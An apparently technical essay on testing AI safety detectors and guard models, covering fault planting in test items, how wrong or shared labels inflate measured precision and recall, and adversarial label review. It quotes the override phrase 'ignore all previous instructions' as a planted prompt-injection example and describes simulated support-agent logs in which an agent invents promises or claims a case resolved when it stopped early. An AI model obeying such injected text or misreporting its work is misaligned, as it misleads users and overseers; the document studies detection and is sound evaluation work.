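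The writer should also keep the items that the original detector gets wrong. Xu and Tao could require their correct version to pass every new check because they had built it to be correct. A safety detector may not be correct, and discarding the items it misses would raise its measured recall without improving the detector. Someone other than the writer should label the items, without knowing which label the writer intended.

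## Planting known faults in the test items

"Mutation testing" can also mean changing the test items instead of the detector. A tester adds something harmful to a harmless item and runs the unmodified detector on the result. Researchers use "mutant" and "killed" for this experiment too, but it tests something different from changing the detector.

| Where the fault goes | What the experiment tests | What an unnoticed fault means |
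|---|---|---|
| Into the detector | The test suite | The suite would pass a detector with that fault |
| Into an item | The detector | The detector misses that kind of harm |

When testers can't change the detector, they have to plant faults in the test items instead. A company that rents access to a closed model can't delete one of the model's rules or retrain it without one category of data, but it can send the model items and read the verdicts.

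Planting faults also produces labelled items. The tester labels the altered item harmful because they planted the fault in it, and the original serves as a harmless item on the same topic. Nobody has to read either item to label it, although the labels can still be wrong.

### One fault in many forms

Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, tested tools that scan software for misuse of cryptography. The CryptoGuard failures that Hill describes come from this study. The researchers collected 105 known kinds of misuse from 20 years of academic and industrial sources, then wrote 12 operators that express a misuse in different ways. For example, a programmer can pass the name of the outdated cipher DES straight to a function or store it in a variable first. Their framework, MASC, inserted 20,303 such misuses into real apps, and they ran nine detectors on the modified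 apps.

The detectors had 19 undocumented flaws, or 76 cases if each flaw is counted once for every detector that had it. In 45 of these cases (59%), the detector caught the standard form of the misuse but missed a variant. A test set with one standard example of each misuse would have revealed only the other 31. Two popular tools missed "DES" when it was stored in a variable.

A safety suite with only one wording for each kind of harm has the same weakness. The guard models in Karne's study flagged nearly all the blunt requests but far fewer of the indirect ones.

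### Long lists and easy faults

A high detection rate on planted faults can be misleading, as *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) shows for LLM judges. The researchers started with 50 pairs, each with a text about a software system and a diagram of its main concepts. They applied 11 operators to the diagrams, such as removing a class or adding an attribute from an unrelated field, which produced 547 faulty diagrams. Three language models, each run with two prompts, then listed the problems they found in every faulty diagram, giving 3,282 judgements.

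A program compared each listed problem with a short description of the planted fault. If the wording of any problem was similar enough, the fault counted as detected. By this measure, the judges detected 82.4% of the faults.

The rule favours judges that report many problems, because each one is another chance to match the planted fault. If an irrelevant complaint has a 5% chance of resembling the fault, a judge that lists 3 irrelevant complaints would get credit for 14% of the faults by accident, and one that lists 20 would get credit for 64%.

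Delcourt and colleagues saw signs of this effect. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex detected similar shares of the faults, 86.6% and 87.1%. But when people checked the problems that the two judges reported on ten unaltered diagrams, they found 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's complaints valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's.

Across the six combinations of model and prompt, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.624 with this human measure of precision. The two measures agreed on which combination was better in 11 of 15 comparisons. This is weak support for using one in place of the other, because with only six points, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong about 19% of the time. The human measure is also uncertain, since the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the complaints.

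The choice of faults also affects the overall detection rate, so a tester could raise it by planting more faults that are easy to detect. The judges detected 97.8% of attributes from an unrelated field but only 62.3% of missing attributes. The average detection rate across the 11 operators is about 81%, slightly below the published total of 82.4%. Without the two easiest operators, the average drops to 77%.

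Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Actions with Receipts*. Their system attaches a receipt to each claim an AI agent makes, recording the source passage and the steps that led to the claim, and a verifier checks the receipts. They took 16 valid receipts and damaged each in nine structural ways, such as changing a hash, altering a quotation or reordering the steps. The verifier rejected all 144 damaged receipts, but it accepted all 16 test claims that imitated the source's wording without being supported by it.

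Hu and colleagues expected this, because the verifier tests support only by comparing words. It accepts a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the source passage. If the source reads "The bridge opened in 1932", the claim "The bridge closed in 1932" passes because four of its five words match. Pooling all ten kinds of damage would give a detection rate of 144/160, or 90%, and hide a complete failure on the only kind that depends on meaning.

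They also tested a stricter rule that looks for conflicting numbers, names and statements. On 20 hand-picked cases, it accepted none of the 11 unsupported claims, while the word rule accepted 8. On 384 new cases that people had labelled independently, the stricter rule wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims and the word rule 32.3%. The stricter rule was still better on the new cases, but the small set had overstated how well it worked.

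### Comparing each altered item with its original

Running the detector on the original items as well shows whether it is responding to the planted fault. Groce, Ahmed and colleagues did this in *Evaluating and Improving Static Analysis Tools Via Differential Mutation Analysis* for tools that look for bugs in code without running it. A tool gets credit for a fault only if it reports more problems in the altered program than in the original. They then divide the share of faults detected by the average number of problems the tool reports in the originals, so a tool gains nothing by reporting problems everywhere.

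Their operators make general changes to code, such as deleting a statement, and some of these changes do no harm, so the labels are only probably right. This matters less when every tool is tested on the same altered programs. The comparison also shows what each tool lacks. From faults that one tool caught and another missed, the researchers found three new checks to add to the best of three tools for blockchain programs.

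For a detector that only flags or passes an item, the same idea gives a simple measure:

paired discrimination = share of altered items flagged − share of their originals flagged

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how different this can be from recall. The test items are logs of a simulated customer-support agent. A script handles each case correctly, and to make a faulty log, a program then plants one fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The set has 100 clean logs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

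| Judge | Recall | Share of clean logs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and final reply | 0.613 | 0.33 | +0.163 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 0.857 | 0 | +0.829 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 0.990 | 1.00 | −0.012 |

The last column covers the 251 faults whose originals the judges also saw, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other two.

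Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and reply gets identical text for the faulty log and its original, so it cannot detect the fault. Its recall on these types still ranged from 34% to 76%, because it often flagged the clean logs too. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, recall on these types fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was again zero.

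The smaller model had the highest recall but could not tell faulty logs from clean ones. It flagged 397 of the 400 logs, for an F1 of 0.852. Flagging every log would have scored 0.857, because three-quarters of them are faulty. Although the model's decision to flag a log was uninformative, it named the correct faulty step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so its output did depend on the logs' contents to some extent.

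When told to check every step, the larger judge model caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. It caught only 9 of the 50 faults in which the agent ended a correct log with an invented promise, such as a promise to cancel a subscription that didn't exist. The program that planted these promises chose from only four sentences. The judge caught one of them all 8 times it appeared and the other three only once in 42 appearances, so the 50 faults are closer to four separate tests than to 50.

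### Whether the planted labels are correct

The label for a planted fault is wrong if the change doesn't have the intended effect. Adding "ignore all previous instructions" to an email can turn it into an attack, but adding it to a lesson about prompt injection may only give the lesson another example. The label can also be wrong because the original was flawed. Delcourt and colleagues note that if a diagram already contains a superfluous class, removing that class improves the diagram.

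In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that decides whether an AI agent's code gives the same results as existing scientific software. They planted real errors, such as wrong units, and harmless differences, such as listing the faces of a 3D shape in another order. Their first audit used conspicuous changes, and they warn that such tests can overstate reliability. They then made a harder set, adjusted the detector until it made no mistakes on that set, and froze it. On 1,200 new cases, the detector's verdict differed from the planted label 9 times.

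Two annotators judged 200 of the new cases in a blinded review and agreed with each other on 96%. After adjudication, the human verdict matched the planted label in 196 cases (98%, with a 95% interval of about 95% to 99%). Agreement was lower, at 14 of 16, for cases from tasks that the researchers had marked in advance as high-risk.

Labels that are 98% correct are accurate enough to establish that a detector misses a third of the planted faults, but not whether its error rate is 1% or 2%. By the human verdicts, the program made four mistakes in the 200 cases, the same number as the planted labels. If it disagreed with the planted labels at the same rate in these cases as in the full audit, it would have disagreed about twice, so three of its four mistakes would have matched wrong labels and been scored as correct.

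Labels tend to be least certain for the faults that are hardest to detect. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases from trial runs and confirmed that 69 made the diagram worse. The other ten had little negative effect. Keeping only obvious faults makes the labels reliable but the test easy, so it is better to keep the difficult ones and have someone check them.

Labels written by hand can also be wrong. Ami and colleagues point out that the OWASP Benchmark, a hand-made test set for security tools, labeled an insecure use of the AES cipher as secure until someone reported the error in March 2020.

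### Clues left by the planting

Even when the labels are correct, the way a tester prepares the items can reveal the answers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) studied AI code review, in which language models report defects in a program. Another language model, the scorer, decides whether each reported claim is true. To test the scorer, Kwon made false claims by changing one detail in true ones, such as a location or a number, and mixed them with unaltered claims.

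In the first version of the test, every false claim had an identifier beginning "PC-M" and every true claim one beginning "PC-T". True and false claims also alternated. A scorer could have got a perfect result without reading the code, so Kwon discarded the set and built another with meaningless identifiers and the claims in random order. On the new set, the scorer rejected all 12 false claims and accepted 11 of the 12 true ones, leaving one undecided.

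Six of the false claims said that the code was correct, which is odd in a defect report, so the scorer could have rejected them by their form alone. It also rejected the other six, which it could judge only by reading the code. But six is a very small sample, and Kwon roughly estimates that the scorer could still miss up to half of such claims.

An obvious clue doesn't always affect the result. An earlier set of invented claims had identifiers containing the word "SEED", and Kwon tested the scorer with and without those identifiers. It rejected 12 out of 12 claims both times. The claims were still a poor test, because Kwon had written them at three levels of difficulty and the scorer rejected them all, so they didn't show where it would start to fail.

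Planting a fault can leave a clue inside the test item. When Mohammadi's program changed a refund, it kept the original reply, so in 75 faulty logs the reply stated a different amount from the one the agent had paid. When a language model ran the support desk, its reply stated the correct amount paid in all 20 refunds. A judge could therefore catch the planted faults by spotting a mismatch that real logs might not contain.

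Adding a harmful sentence to a safety item also makes the item longer, so a detector could pick out the altered items by length instead of harm. To prevent this, the tester can add a harmless sentence of similar length to each original, in the same position. The tester can then run a few trivial detectors based on length, position and identifiers, none of which should be able to separate the harmful items from the harmless ones.

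### Planted faults and natural ones

The tester chooses which faults to plant and how many, so detection rates on planted items do not predict recall in deployment. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 support cases to see what faults it would make on its own. Fixed rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty logs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The rules can't recognise two of the six fault types, so there may have been other faults.

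In the same round of tests, the judge that checked every step caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 natural ones. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the case. The planting program never produced this kind of early stop. A tester who finds such a miss can write a new operator that plants the same kind of fault in other logs.

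## How wrong labels change measured precision and recall

The correct label for a planted fault is known in advance, but someone has to label natural items, and some of those labels will be wrong. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites medical research in which experts disagreed on up to 25% of cases and remote-sensing research in which they disagreed on about 30%. The effect on measured precision and recall depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the detector makes the same mistakes.

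### Mistakes unrelated to the detector's

Suppose a labeller correctly labels a share s of the harmful items and a share t of the harmless ones. The labeller's mistakes are independent of the detector's if the labeller mislabels harmful items at the same rate whether or not the detector flags them, and the same holds for harmless items.

To derive measured precision, start with the flagged items. A share P of them (the true precision) is harmful, and the labeller marks s of these as harmful. The remaining 1 − P are harmless, and the labeller wrongly marks 1 − t of these as harmful. So:

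- measured precision = P × s + (1 − P) × (1 − t)

To derive measured recall, start with the items that the labeller marks as harmful, and let w be the share of them that really are. The detector flags a share R of the harmful items (its true recall) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). With p as the true prevalence:

- measured recall = R × w + f × (1 − w)
- w = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

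In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 items are harmful. The detector flags 160 of them (recall R = 0.80) and 20 of the 800 harmless items (false positive rate f = 0.025), so its true precision is 160/180 = 0.889. The labeller correctly labels 90% of the harmful items and 95% of the harmless ones.

| Items | Labeller marks as harmful | Labeller marks as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 160 harmful, flagged | 144 | 16 |
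| 40 harmful, passed | 36 | 4 |
| 20 harmless, flagged | 1 | 19 |
| 780 harmless, passed | 39 | 741 |

The labeller marks 220 items as harmful. The detector flags 180 items, including 145 of those 220, so measured precision is 145/180 = 0.806 and measured recall is 145/220 = 0.659. Recall falls further than precision because the labeller wrongly marks as harmful 39 harmless items that the detector correctly passed. These make up more than half of the 75 apparent misses.

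With labels like these, even a perfect detector would fail the running example's criterion, which requires a recall of at least 0.85. It would flag the 200 harmful items, of which the labeller marks 180 as harmful, so its measured precision would be 180/200 = 0.90. Because the labeller marks 220 items as harmful in total, the detector's measured recall would be 180/220 = 0.818.

A measured precision above this ceiling suggests that the labeller and the detector make the same mistakes. The detector in the running example has a measured precision of 0.947, or 180 of 190 flags. If the labeller caught only 90% of harmful items and made independent mistakes, even a detector with no false alarms would reach that precision only about 1.4% of the time.

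### When unrelated mistakes raise precision

Independent mistakes can also make precision look better than it is. This happens when the false alarms that the labeller wrongly marks as harmful outnumber the correct flags that the labeller wrongly marks as harmless:

(1 − P) × (1 − t) > P × (1 − s), or P < (1 − t) / ((1 − s) + (1 − t))

In the invented case, the threshold is 0.05/0.15, so measured precision would exceed true precision only for a detector whose true precision is below one third. The threshold is much higher if annotators mark anything doubtful as harmful. Suppose they correctly label 95% of harmful items but only 80% of harmless ones. Measured precision then exceeds true precision for any detector whose true precision is below 0.80. A detector with a true precision of 0.30 would have a measured precision of 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.425.

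Measured recall is a weighted average of the true recall, R, and the rate at which the detector flags harmless items, f. It therefore falls below R for any detector that flags harmful items more often than harmless ones.

Recall does not depend on prevalence when the labels are correct, but Foody points out that it can when they are imperfect. If only 1% of items were harmful and everything else in the invented case stayed the same, the labeller would wrongly mark about five harmless items as harmful for every harmful item marked correctly. Measured recall would be 0.144, although the detector still catches 80% of harmful items. Measured precision would be 0.258, slightly above the true value of 0.244. A team that measures recall on a random sample of real traffic may therefore be measuring it mostly on harmless items that its annotators mislabelled.

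### Mistakes that the detector shares

If the labeller and the detector tend to be wrong about the same items, measured precision and recall are both higher than they would be if the mistakes were independent. The number of flagged items and the number of items labelled harmful don't change, but more items are in both groups, and that overlap is the numerator of both scores.

Each set of imperfect labels below contains 60 mistakes, so all three sets are 94% accurate.

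| Labels for the same detector output | Marked harmful | Marked harmful and flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 200 | 160 | 0.889 | 0.80 |
| 60 independent mistakes | 220 | 145 | 0.806 | 0.659 |
| 60 mistakes, shared as far as possible | 220 | 180 | 1.00 | 0.818 |
| Copied from the detector | 180 | 180 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the labeller marks all 20 of the detector's false alarms as harmful, and the detector also misses all 20 of the harmful items that the labeller misses. Between the second and third rows, precision rises above its true value well before recall does. For example, an overlap of 170 items would give a precision of 0.944, which is too high, and a recall of 0.773, which is too low.

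Medical researchers often face this problem when they judge a new test by an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the older test finds only half of the people who have the disease and never gives a false positive. The new test has a true recall of 80%. Measured against the older test, its recall is also 80% if the two tests' mistakes are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, measured recall is 96%.

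Measured precision would still be too low in that example. The published figures imply that the new test has a false-positive rate of 10%, which gives a true precision of 0.67 and a measured precision of 0.40. The older test misses so many people with the disease that many of the new test's correct positives count as false alarms. Shared mistakes always raise measured precision and recall compared with independent mistakes, but they don't always raise both above their true values.

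Foody's simulations include a classifier that is no better than a coin toss but gets a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the confusion matrix. Label mistakes that are independent of the classifier's mistakes could not cause this, because a coin toss would be unrelated to the labels as well as to the truth.

If s and t are known, you can solve the formulas for independent mistakes to estimate the true precision and recall, but this is risky if the detector and the labels may share mistakes. In simulations reported in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the mistakes of the test and the reference were correlated.

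### How labels come to share the detector's mistakes

One common cause is using similar models for detection and labelling. The two CatchBench judges that had perfect recall on their own labels are an extreme case. A team can look for this problem by scoring the detector again with labels from a different model family. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes such a check on Laya, a classifier that chooses among several options for each message. The second labeller disagreed with the original labels on 37 of 1,065 items (3.5%). Switching to the new labels lowered Laya's measured accuracy from 90.2% to 89.6% on one set of items and from 95.3% to 94.3% on another.

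Laya matched the original labels on an average of 22 of the 37 disputed items. If the second labeller were right about all 37, Laya's overall accuracy would drop by between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points. The check therefore limits how much the disputed labels could have inflated Laya's measured accuracy, but it can't find mistakes that both labellers make.

A shared rule has the same effect as a shared model. If a team uses a word list to pick out items for human review and labels the rest harmless, any harmful item without a listed word gets the wrong label. A detector that relies on the same list will miss those items, and each miss will count as a true negative.

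The labels in Virus-MNIST, a collection of malware files drawn as small images, come entirely from k-means, an algorithm that sorted the files into ten groups by similarity, using no knowledge of malware. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) ran k-means again on the raw bytes and recovered 77% of the published labels. They call the accuracy reported on this collection "substantially circular". Their own image classifier reached 92.3% on a random split, which mostly shows that it can reproduce the k-means groups.

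Duplicates can carry wrong labels from the training data into the test set. Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of the test images in another collection, MalNet-Tiny, were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. If both copies have the same wrong label, a detector that memorises the training copy will be scored as correct when it repeats the mistake on the test copy.

Annotators may also see the detector's verdict before they label an item. Suppose that in the invented case they copy the verdict for half of the items and label the rest independently, as accurately as before. Measured precision is then 0.903 and measured recall 0.813, both higher than the true values. If they copy the verdict for 61% of items, the detector passes the running example's criterion, even though its true precision and recall are both too low to pass.

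Editing labels after seeing the results can inflate the score even if every edit is correct. A team disappointed by a score will naturally check the apparent misses and false alarms. With the labels in the third row of the table, it would find 40 apparent misses, 20 of which are harmless. Correcting those 20 labels raises recall from 0.818 to 180/200 = 0.90, further from the true 0.80. The team never checks the 40 items that the labeller and the detector both got wrong, because the label and the detector's output match on those items.

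Finally, the labeller may see no more than the detector. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI tools that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image as the tool, or the source of the labels was unclear. One commercial product had a recall of 92.3% when the labels came from experts reading the same images, but 47.9% when they came from blinded readings of separate three-dimensional scans. Differences between the patients in the two evaluations may explain part of the gap. A safety suite could have the same fault if the annotators and the detector read only the last message of each conversation and the harm is in an earlier one.

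### A detector trained on the same mistakes

Training a detector on labels with the same mistakes as the test labels can also inflate its score. In BigVul and DiverseVul, two collections of program functions used to test tools that look for security flaws, functions changed by security patches are labelled vulnerable, but a patch often changes harmless code too. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an AI agent rebuild the old software and try to trigger a fault in each function labelled vulnerable. In BigVul, the agent confirmed about 40% of these labels, changed 43% to "not vulnerable", and could not settle the rest.

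Zhang and Chen then rescored several detectors without retraining them. The table shows the results for LineVul, a language model fine-tuned on the original labels.

| Test set | BigVul precision | BigVul recall | DiverseVul precision | DiverseVul recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.907 | 0.809 | 0.259 | 0.401 |
| After the audit, without relabelled functions | 0.757 | 0.816 | 0.163 | 0.396 |
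| After the audit, with relabelled functions as not vulnerable | 0.467 | 0.816 | 0.158 | 0.396 |

Relabelling accounts for only part of the drop in precision on BigVul, from 0.907 to 0.467. In the second row, every remaining function has its original label, yet precision has already fallen to 0.757. The audit removed more than half of the functions labelled vulnerable and relatively few of the others, so there are about three times as many false alarms for each vulnerable function. Precision falls to 0.467 when the relabelled functions are added back as not vulnerable. By this reckoning, about a third of the drop comes from the change in the population and two-thirds from the relabelling. On DiverseVul, where the agent changed only 11% of the labels it checked, nearly the whole drop comes from the change in the population.

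Of every 100 BigVul functions that LineVul flags in the last row, about 47 are confirmed vulnerable, 38 are relabelled functions and 15 are other functions. The published figures also imply that LineVul flagged most of the relabelled functions. It had probably learned to recognise code that security patches tend to change, whether or not that code was vulnerable, and flagging such code was scored as correct under the original labels.

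Retraining is hard to judge for the same reason. On the corrected BigVul test set, a version of LineVul trained on corrected labels has an F1 of 0.665, compared with 0.594 for the original. Without the relabelled functions, the retrained version scores lower than the original, 0.715 against 0.785. Its advantage comes entirely from matching the audit's labels on those functions. That is an improvement if the audit was right, but otherwise the retrained version has learned the audit's mistakes. Zhang and Chen trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

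Some evidence suggests that the audit was mostly right. Zhang and Chen judged 200 of the agent's BigVul cases before seeing its decisions, and they agreed with 92 of 100 confirmations and 99 of 100 relabellings. Agreement was lower on 92 BigVul functions that other researchers had labelled by hand. The agent matched those labels 77% of the time, about as often as two teams of human labellers agreed with each other.

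The audit checked only functions labelled vulnerable. Changing such a label can turn a true positive into a false positive, but never the reverse, so relabelling could only lower a detector's precision or leave it unchanged. If LineVul flagged vulnerable functions that were mislabelled "not vulnerable", those correct detections still count as false alarms.

### The same alarms with two lists of attacks

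Sometimes two sets of labels differ because their makers count different things as harmful. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined tools that detect intrusions by watching the programs, files and network connections on a computer. They used two published label lists to score the alarms that one tool, MAGIC, raised on a recording called CADETS. Precision was 0.944 with the labels from a tool called ThreaTrace and below 0.001 with those from another, Orthrus.

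Much of the gap comes from the lengths of the lists. When Moon and colleagues tested ThreaTrace on the same recording, ThreaTrace's own list had 12,852 targets among the 357,173 objects it scored, while the Orthrus list had only 46. With the shorter list, a detector that raised 13,000 alarms could have a precision of at most 46/13,000 = 0.0035, even if it found every target. MAGIC also depended on the labels, because its data preparation removed connections to labelled objects from the training data.

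The results for ThreaTrace's 994 alarms show that the choice of list can even reverse the verdict on a detector.

| Label list | Alarms on the list | Expected from 994 random alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace (12,852 targets) | 7 | 36 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| Orthrus (46 targets) | 9 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.196 |

ThreaTrace's precision is below 0.01 with both lists, but it does worse than random flagging when scored with its own list and about 70 times better than random when scored with the other.

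The published method of scoring ThreaTrace, using its own list, gives these same alarms a precision of 0.938. It counts a target as detected if an alarm is within two connections of it, and drops false alarms that are also within two connections of a target. This is a fault in the scoring rule, similar to point adjustment, and correcting the labels would not fix it.

Moon and colleagues do not say which list is right. The lists probably differ in how closely something must be connected to an attack to count as part of it. Safety policies leave similar questions open. For example, one annotator may mark any discussion of making a drug as harmful, while another marks only usable instructions. Neither is wrong until the policy settles the question, but a detector's measured precision could differ greatly depending on whose labels are used.

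### Two judges who agree 90% of the time

High agreement between labellers can hide a large disagreement about harm. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used two safety judges, the guard model Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model, to assess 400 responses to harmful requests.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
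| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The judges give the same label to 361 of the 400 responses, or 90%. Both label 325 of those responses safe. A judge that labeled every response safe would match Llama Guard on 338 responses, or 84.5%.

If the DeepSeek judge's verdicts are the labels, Llama Guard has a precision of 36/62 = 0.58 and a recall of 36/49 = 0.73. If Llama Guard's verdicts are the labels, the DeepSeek judge has a precision of 36/49 = 0.73 and a recall of 36/62 = 0.58. Each judge would fail the running example's criterion if the other supplied the labels.

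These figures measure agreement between the judges, so either judge could be much better than the figures suggest. If Llama Guard were right about all 39 disputed responses and both judges were right about the other 361, Llama Guard's true precision and recall would both be 1.00. Both judges may also be wrong about some of the 361 responses they agree on, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal those errors.

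## Reviewing labels by arguing against them

Adversarial label review can catch mistakes that two labellers share, because someone has to argue that the label is wrong even if nobody doubts it.

### The procedure

1. Write down the definition of harm and freeze it before the review starts.
2. Remove the detector's verdict from everything the reviewers will see.
3. Give a challenger the item, its label and the definition. The challenger writes the best case for the opposite label, quoting the words in the item and the clause in the definition that support it.
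4. Give a defender the same material and the challenger's case. The defender answers under the same rules.
5. Give an adjudicator the item, the definition and the two cases, headed "harmful" and "harmless" and in random order. The adjudicator knows neither the original label nor the item's source, and answers "harmful", "harmless" or "undecidable", naming the clause that settled the question.
6. Have a script compare each answer with the original label. If the adjudicator chose the opposite label, the script counts an overturn. It counts "undecidable" separately.

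A usable definition takes trial and error. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used human labels to check an automated evaluator that decides whether an attempt to get dangerous help from a language model succeeded. Five annotators labelled 600 attempts, but first they all labelled the same ten examples, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. The final rules settle cases that two careful people might decide differently. For example, a response that opens with a refusal but then gives usable instructions counts as a success, unless the instructions are for a different harmful task from the one requested.

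If the definition changes during a review, the team has to repeat every decision the change affects. Otherwise it will have judged early and late items by different standards.

An adjudicator can sometimes infer the label even when it is left off the page. A case that begins "That is a misreading" is obviously the reply, so its writer must be defending the label. To avoid this, each side can write an opening case without seeing the other's, and then one reply. The detector's verdict also reveals the label if the review covers only items on which the two disagree.

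### One item, argued both ways

Suppose that the definition in an invented review includes this clause: "An item is harmful if it asks for help to get money from someone by threatening their safety, reputation or legal status. Asking for payment of a genuine debt is harmless." A user has sent a chatbot this request:

"Write a friendly note to my tenant, who is two months behind. Mention that I know her visa depends on having an address, and that I'd hate for anyone to look into it."

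The label is "harmless" and the detector passes the item, so it counts as a true negative.

The challenger quotes "I'd hate for anyone to look into it" and argues that the landlord is using the tenant's legal status to get the rent. The definition doesn't require an explicit threat. The defender replies that the debt is real, that the definition exempts requests for payment, and that the landlord may only be warning the tenant what eviction would mean for her visa.

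The adjudicator agrees that a landlord may ask for rent, but sees no reason for an eviction warning to mention someone looking into the tenant's visa, except as a threat. The adjudicator therefore rules the message "harmful", which overturns the label and changes the true negative to a false negative. A reviewer who was only checking the label "harmless" might well have read the message as a rent reminder and accepted the label.

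Now suppose the request had ended at "having an address". Both readings would fit, and the definition doesn't cover true remarks that someone could take as a threat. The adjudicator should answer "undecidable" and record the gap, so that whoever is responsible for the policy can settle all such items at once.

### Second opinions, votes and stronger models

The alternative that takes the least work is a second opinion, in which a reviewer sees the item with its label and may change it. The result depends heavily on the reviewer. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), two reviewers from a pool of three checked each of 943 labels describing how a set of search results conflicted. The first reviewer changed 142 labels (15%) and the second changed 48 (5%). The published counts imply that both changed the label on only 19 records. The overturn rate is 2% if a change needs both reviewers and 18%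 if it needs only one, and the counts don't show which is closer to the share of wrong labels.

Majority voting filters out careless mistakes, but it also discards a problem that only one annotator noticed. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 40% chance of spotting a veiled threat. At least two will spot it 35% of the time, while at least one will spot it 78% of the time. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses this difference to find errors in medical answers. Its annotators and a language-model judge only flag possible errors, and an adjudicator decides which are real. Adversarial review goes further by requiring a challenger to look for a problem even when no annotator has flagged one.

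A stronger model can relabel far more items than people can. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel data for a guard model, after finding that many of the original labels reflected keywords instead of context. Gemini's labels differed from the originals on 10,079 of 48,218 texts (20.9%). In 9,738 of those cases (97%), the label changed from a violation to acceptable. Keyword-based labeling could explain this pattern, but so could an overly lenient model. Avinash and colleagues checked only samples of the changes.

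Gemini also disagreed with 20.3% of the labels on 17,004 images. Avinash and colleagues kept the original label on every image marked as a violation, which ruled out 2,104 of the 3,457 proposed changes, so at most 8% of the image labels changed.

The relabelled texts and images include the test sets as well as the training data. The guard model learned from Gemini's labels and explanations, so part of its score may come from repeating Gemini's mistakes.

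### Whether opposition improves labels

Controlled comparisons of debate with simpler methods have had mixed results. The ones below used language models on tasks unrelated to safety, so they are indirect evidence of how well people or models would argue about harm.

*MADIAVE* (2025) tests debate as a way to infer product details that an online listing shows or implies but doesn't state. It compares a five-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o with a vote among ten separate GPT-4o answers, so both methods make ten calls to the model. Debate was right 87.9% of the time, voting 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. Debate's advantage over voting was largest for home products, at 2.6 percentage points. Debate cost more than voting because each call had to include the earlier arguments.

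*TRAE* (2026) labels material on companies' environmental, social and governance records. On items its models were uncertain about, a debate decided by a judge model matched expert labels more often than a majority vote did, at every setting tested.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) found that debate worked poorly for labelling by written guidelines, which is also what safety annotators do. The models drifted into side issues, made early mistakes worse and converged on an agreed answer instead of the right one. The paper attributes the convergence to a lack of separate roles. Adversarial review assigns roles, which should reduce convergence, but a challenger can still lead the discussion away from the definition.

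Assigned positions do not help for long if the debaters can abandon them. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), two models judge whether a passage is relevant to a search. Each starts from an assigned position, criticises the other's argument and may change its answer. If they agree, their answer becomes the label, and if they still disagree at the end, a person decides. This saves human effort, but if both models settle on the same wrong answer, no person reviews it. In an adversarial review, the challenger has to keep arguing and someone else always decides.

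A gain of one or two points would not justify three reviewers per item on a large, easy test set. Adversarial review is easier to justify when a few wrong labels could change whether a detector passes, or when earlier labellers probably made the same mistakes as the detector.

### What reviews of published labels have changed

None of the reviews in this part required anyone to argue against a label, but they show how much the design of a review affects its result.

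Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) came close to using a challenger in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm compared the labels with a model's predictions, picked out likely mistakes and suggested a replacement for each. Five crowd workers then judged each suspect item, or a sample of the suspect items in the largest datasets. A label stood if at least three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the suspect labels failed this review, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips. The algorithm was therefore useful for finding possible errors, but applying its corrections without review would have introduced many new ones.

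Timm and colleagues reviewed the 84 labels on which their annotators and the automated evaluator disagreed. In this second pass, reviewers saw only the request and the response. They changed the label from success to failure for 16 of the 74 apparent misses, and from failure to success for 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms.

| | Original labels | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's misses | 74 | 58 |
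| Evaluator's false alarms | 10 | 8 |
| Precision | 186/196 = 0.949 | 188/196 = 0.959 |
| Recall | 186/260 = 0.715 | 188/246 = 0.764 |

The review also changed a finding about GPT-5.5. The original labels included five successful attacks on the model, all of which the evaluator had missed, but the labels included none after the second pass.

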